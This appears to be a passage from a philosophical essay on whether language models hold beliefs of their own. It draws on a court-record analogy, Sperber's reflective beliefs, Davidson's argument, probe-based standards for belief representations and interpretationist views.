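A simpler argument does not rely on decoupling. The model connects some contents with Anna and others with Ben. If a content belongs to none of the characters, it must be the model's own, because it could belong to nobody else.

Suppose a court keeps a searchable record of a hit-and-run trial, with every statement filed under its speaker. One witness, Lane, said that the car was green, and another, Ortiz, said that it was blue. A clerk who searches for either name finds what that witness said. The record separates the two claims perfectly, but it has no belief about the color of the car.

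Suppose a faulty microphone leaves one statement in the record, "the headlights were off", without a speaker's name. The missing name shows only that the source is unknown, not that the record itself believes the headlights were off. Similarly, "In reality the cup is red" does not express any character's belief, but it is still part of a story that someone wrote. Much of a model's training text has no named author, though people wrote nearly all of it.

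A defender might point out that the record contains information that belongs to no witness, namely *that Ortiz said the car was blue*. Any system that files claims under speakers must have an outermost layer of this kind. This is a better argument, because a person who attributes a belief to her brother has a belief of her own, that he believes it. But the record only stores the entries, while the court's staff treat them as facts about the trial. A person reading a novel can also represent that Anna believes the cup is blue without believing that Anna exists.

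Filing "the car was green" under a new heading, "The record", would only add another speaker. It would not give the record a view of its own. Sperber (1997) makes a similar point about people in *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*. Suppose Mary's mind contains the representation "I believe that P". She might be doubting it or imagining it, so its presence does not show that she believes P. She also has to treat the whole representation as a fact. Adding a second "I believe that" in front of the first does not help, because she might be doubting or imagining the longer representation too.

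Sperber concludes that a mind needs a store whose contents it treats as facts simply because they are there. He calls this store a data-base or, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, a belief box. A content in the store counts as a belief because the person can use it freely as a premise in working out what else is true and what to do. It doesn't need a label marking it as the person's own.

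So instead of a heading, we could give the record some new abilities:

1. It compares the witnesses' statements with other evidence, such as green paint on the victim's bicycle, and settles on a color for the car.
2. It uses this result to work out other things, such as that Ortiz was mistaken and that a green car in a nearby garage is worth examining.
3. It revises the result, and whatever it inferred from it, if a laboratory finds that the paint came from a gate.
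4. It acts on the result by sending an officer to the garage.

With only the first ability, the record would have an estimate but never use it. With all four, it would go beyond Sperber's example of a simple cognitive system, a mouse that forms a plan to flee when it receives new information that a cat is approaching. Sperber leaves open whether to call such information a belief in an animal with no language or concept of belief. The record could already tell the witnesses apart perfectly, so none of the four additions improves that ability. If we deleted the witnesses' names after the first step, the system would still have a view about the car.

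Language models differ a lot from the original record. Capable models make decisions about kidney patients that fit a stable estimate of the risk, and a model trained to speak as Darwin gave up Darwin's errors more readily than his true beliefs. These findings suggest that models have some of the added abilities, but the findings are independent of the evidence that models can keep characters' beliefs separate.

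### Beliefs that rest on a source

People also hold many beliefs in the form "experts say that ...", which seem to lie somewhere between the bare record and the improved one. Sperber distinguishes *intuitive beliefs*, which are in the store that a person treats as fact, from *reflective beliefs*, which she holds inside a *validating context*, a further belief that gives her a reason to accept the content. He writes the combination as V(R), where R is the content and V might be "my teacher, who knows about these things, said that" or "it has been proved that". The person believes V(R) intuitively and R reflectively.

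In one of Sperber's examples, a girl called Lisa hears her science teacher say there are millions of suns in the universe. Until then she thought "Sun" was the name of a single object. She trusts her teacher and is now willing to say there are millions of suns, and she can even infer that there are a lot of them. But she does not yet know what makes something a sun, so she can only believe that there are millions of "suns", whatever her teacher means by the word.

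Sperber accepts that people often don't keep beliefs in this form for long. Once they accept that a reliable person said something, they add it directly to their own store of facts, which he calls "disquotational incontinence". For example, a traveler who learns the time of the last train from a railway employee may remember the time months later and forget who told her. But Lisa cannot take the claim out of its context, because she lacks the concept she would need to represent it among her own facts. A boy who believes on his teacher's word that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one is in a similar position. Sperber thinks that many scientific beliefs also stay in a validating context, even when people understand them well.

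A model might likewise treat the claim that light needs nothing to carry it only as something that physics textbooks say. It could still give this answer to a student and use it to correct an essay. On Sperber's account, the model would then have a reflective belief about light, provided it also took for granted, as an intuitive belief, that the textbooks are reliable. If it treated nothing as fact, it could not have reflective beliefs either, just as adding the statement "expert witnesses are reliable" to the court record would not turn the witnesses' testimony into the record's own beliefs.

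Sperber's account also shows why a model can reason from a claim without believing it. Suppose Mary believes that Peter thinks the earth is flat, though she rejects this herself. To work out what else Peter thinks, she can temporarily take "the earth is flat" out of its context, infer that the earth is not spherical, and then put this conclusion back under "Peter believes that". To tell whether a model believes something, researchers therefore need to check whether its conclusions stay inside a frame such as "Peter believes that" or also affect what it does elsewhere.

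Models often handle claims in a prompt somewhat as people handle reflective beliefs. They may name the prompt as their source, and they give more weight to an encyclopedia than to a Reddit post. Training, by contrast, tends to separate a claim from its context. The models trained on documents marked as false still learned from them that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic race. This goes further than disquotational incontinence, because Sperber's opponents suppose only that people drop a context that supports a claim, and these models dropped one that denied it.

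### Does a believer need the concept of belief?

So far, representing other people's beliefs has turned out not to be *enough* for having beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that something like it is *necessary*. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out the argument, which Davidson used to deny that animals have beliefs, as follows:

1. If a creature has any propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
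2. If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
3. If it has the concept of belief, it has language.
4. So if it has any propositional attitudes, it has language.

The second premise matters most for language models. If Davidson is right, a model that cannot represent anything *as a belief* has no beliefs, however well it answers questions about physics. Evidence that a model has the concept of belief would remove this obstacle, but it would not show that the model has beliefs, because Davidson argues only that the concept is necessary for belief.

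Davidson supported the second premise with the example of surprise. Someone who reaches into her pocket for her keys and finds it empty is surprised. On Davidson's view, she can be surprised only if she recognizes that her belief was false, which requires the concept of belief.

Roskies replies that the argument fails however we understand "the concept of belief". On a demanding reading, a creature has the concept only if it can pass a false-belief task. Two- and three-year-olds usually fail, but they say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If some infants understand false beliefs, as a few researchers claim, the concept does not require language and the third premise is false.

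On a less demanding reading of "concept of belief", a creature needs only to grasp that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Surprise would then be good evidence that it has the concept, but infants seem to be capable of surprise before they can talk. In experiments that Roskies cites, Karen Wynn showed five-month-olds one toy going behind a screen and then another. The infants looked longer when the screen dropped to reveal only one toy. Roskies thinks Davidson's premises are all true only if the meaning of "concept of belief" changes partway through, which would make the argument invalid.

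A supporter of Davidson could say that the infants looked longer because what they saw did not match what they expected, and that they were not thinking about their own expectations. This may well be true, but it doesn't help Davidson much. If an infant can expect two toys without any concept of belief, her expectation looks very much like a belief that there are two toys.

Animals raise the same difficulty. Sperber's *Introduction* to a collection of essays on metarepresentation says that researchers assume most species cannot represent representations. On Davidson's view, those species would have no beliefs. Yet Roskies points out that when ecologists use decision theory to study how animals look for food, they often find that the animals' choices are close to optimal. A natural explanation is that the animals act on what they want and what they take to be true.

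Nichols and Stich define belief by the role a representation plays, so on their account a crow can believe that there is food in a pipe without having any beliefs about its beliefs. Sperber agrees that someone can hold an intuitive belief without being able to reflect on it.

Davidson's supporters could fall back on the claim that animals have something simpler than belief, and that only creatures with the concept of belief have real beliefs. What we should conclude about models would then depend on how much that concept requires. A lack of language would not rule models out, as it would a crow. A model that separates Anna's belief from the cup's real color may have the concept in a weak sense. On Perner's stricter account, the model has to represent Anna as *mistaken* about the real cup, and nobody has yet shown that models do this.

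### Four standards for a belief inside a model

If belief depends on what a representation does, researchers need a way to tell which representations count as beliefs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a belief-like representation should meet four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each standard is a matter of degree. Such a representation would mark sentences as true or false inside the model and help determine what the model writes. The two main candidates are the value slot together with the reality router, and the directions in a model's activations that researchers find with truth probes.

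*Accuracy* means that the beliefs researchers read off a model should mostly be true where the model ought to know the answer. This matters because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. We cannot usefully apply this standard to the slot and router, because the cup has whatever color the text gives it. Truth probes can meet it, but a good score may be misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein examined Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's probes, which were trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", without any negations. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

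Researchers can also check a probe's accuracy only on settled questions, and there the probe could be tracking what is easy to verify online or what scientists accept instead of what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore don't rely on accuracy alone.

*Coherence* requires consistent answers. If a model believes that Paris is in France, it should disbelieve that Paris is not in France. It should also treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. The value slot does not clearly meet this requirement, since in one small model researchers could change the color that the model reported for an object without changing what it concluded from that color. Coherence is also not enough to show that beliefs are the model's own, because what most people in the West believe is roughly coherent, and so are the opinions of a well-written Darwin character.

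*Uniformity* requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The slot works for both colors and materials, and some routers work across beliefs, counterfactuals and the past. This shows that models treat different *frames* alike, but not that they mark their own beliefs about different subjects in the same way. The evidence from truth probes is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction of truth seemed to differ even between plain and negated statements about cities.

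Herrmann and Levinstein say that a direction that flips depending on the topic is not uniform. Gemma's truth scores, which reversed for chakras but not for general science, seem to be an example. However, the model's beliefs might instead have changed during the conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a single conversation.

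Uniformity is the most practical of the four standards. Without it, researchers who had found a model's beliefs about cities would not know where to look for its beliefs about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, but it would not have a single representation of truth.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation in a way that suits a belief. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a model must recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. Researchers first shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, the representation has affected a decision, not just the model's answer about whether the sentence is true.

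The slot and the routers affect what a model writes, but the experiments tested only which word came next, such as a color or a material. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that even the links between a model's representations of other people's beliefs and its planning are brittle, and that they often work only when the model is explicitly prompted to use those representations. Marks and Tegmark showed that changing a truth direction could change whether a model judged a statement true. This comes closer to testing the model's own beliefs, but it is still further from a decision than the umbrella test is.

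The slot and router meet the standard of use in a narrow sense and are hard to assess against the other standards. Truth directions are better candidates for the model's own beliefs, because they concern facts the model learned in training.

### When behavior is enough

*Interpretationists* would not require a model to have a particular mechanism in order to have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder quote a formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. Davidson was an interpretationist, though he thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs. Daniel Dennett, another interpretationist, wrote that any system we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

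Smith and colleagues similarly say that an explicit representation may be sufficient for a belief but is not necessary. A chess program might often make a *discovered attack*, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent who notices this can predict the program's play, even if the program only searches through possible moves and has no internal representation of discovered attacks. Beliefs could likewise be real patterns in behavior.

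The view risks counting too many things as believers. For example, we can predict a thermometer's readings by supposing that it has beliefs about the temperature. According to *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), Dennett's answer is that a system is a believer only if treating it as one explains its behavior better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. A harder case is an enormous table that stores a sensible reply to every possible question. The table has beliefs if only behavior matters, but not if beliefs must take part in reasoning.

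Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, according to most theories of belief, *language agents* already have beliefs. A language agent combines a language model with other software that stores its observations and plans. Examples include the simulated characters in a town called Smallville. A program writes each character's observations as sentences in a memory file. The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and plans the character's day. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That character met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like.

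A Smallville character is much like the court record with its extra abilities, because it has a file of sentences that another part of the system uses to decide what to do. Interpretationists can point to the party, which would be hard to explain unless the character wanted to hold one. *Dispositionalists*, who identify a belief with a tendency to act as though something were true, can point to the same behavior. Representationalists can point to the sentences in the file, because the program makes them play the role of beliefs.

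However, these beliefs seem to belong to the character, not the language model. If someone gave the same model another character's file, it would plan that character's day just as well. The example makes a good case that a system *containing* a language model can have beliefs, but it does not show what the model itself takes to be true.

Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about language models on their own. They argue that having beliefs requires both internal representations and stable dispositions to act, and they think models clearly have the representations. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive evidence of such dispositions, because a model's outputs would have to be stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing goals.

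Smolin and Wilder's results on decisions strengthen the case somewhat. They also fitted their formula using two of their three subjects, such as kidney disease and the werewolf game, and predicted the models' decisions in the third. They did the same with ways of describing a decision, such as a bet or a probability threshold. For the most capable models, the predictions remained highly accurate even when both the subject and the description were new. An interpretationist can count this as direct evidence of belief, but Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

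A language model's behaviour is harder to interpret than an animal's. As Smith and colleagues explain, we can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because we have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or escape. With a language model, we may be unsure about both its beliefs and its goals. In an ordinary conversation it also only produces text, so researchers have no separate action to compare with what it says. A model that works as a software agent does take such actions. If it says that a file is safe to delete but makes a backup first, researchers have some reason to doubt that it believes what it said.

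This also weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside models. They argued that behavior would reveal little because models did not make long-term plans and could not collect winnings from a bet. Models that work as agents now do make long-term plans. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, go further and argue that matching internal features or circuits to beliefs is too fragile, so research on models' internals should start from behavior.

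An interpretationist also has to decide whether to interpret the character, the model or the whole series of conversations. To find the model's own beliefs, she would have to look for patterns that persist when its role changes.

### What each theory would let us conclude

Suppose researchers found that a large model had a complete mechanism for keeping each person's beliefs separate, in long stories as well as short ones. The table shows what this would establish under each theory.

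| Theory of belief | Does the model track others' beliefs? | Does it have its own? | What else would own belief require? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief as a role in reasoning and action (Nichols and Stich, Sperber) | Yes | Not shown | Contents that the model freely uses as premises and acts on |
| Davidson | Yes, but perhaps without the concept of belief | Not shown, though the mechanism might remove an obstacle | The concept of belief, and behavior that makes sense as rational |
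| Herrmann and Levinstein's standards | Yes, though the standards do not address this | Not shown | A representation of truth that is accurate, coherent, uniform and used |
| Interpretationism, and dispositionalism about behavior | Yes, if its behavior shows this | Not shown by the mechanism | Actions that its supposed beliefs and desires predict well |
| Dispositionalism that includes conscious experience | Only in the sense of using the information | Not shown | The right behavior and reasoning, and also the right experiences |

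"Tracking" here must mean only that the model keeps information about who believes what and uses it to answer questions or predict what people will do. If tracking Anna's belief meant *believing* that she has it, the second column would already assume an answer to the third. A successful probe alone would not show that the model tracks beliefs even in this modest sense.

The last theory in the table is the most demanding, because it holds that a full-fledged believer also has certain conscious experiences. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Eric Schwitzgebel as a defender of this theory, and note that on his view a system with the right behavior and reasoning but no experiences would be a borderline case. Studying how a model separates Anna's belief from reality would not tell us whether the model has these experiences, so it could not settle whether the model is a full-fledged believer.

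A model without such a mechanism could still have beliefs, except perhaps on Davidson's view. A crow may have beliefs yet be unable to represent anyone else's, and a model that constantly confused Anna's belief with Ben's could still rely on a stable estimate of a patient's risk of kidney disease.

The mechanism could still help researchers look for a model's own beliefs. When they find a belief that may be the model's own, they can use what they know about the routers to change whose perspective the model is answering from. If the belief then disappears, it probably belonged to a character. If it continues to affect the model's advice and decisions from every perspective, it is a much better candidate for something the model itself believes.
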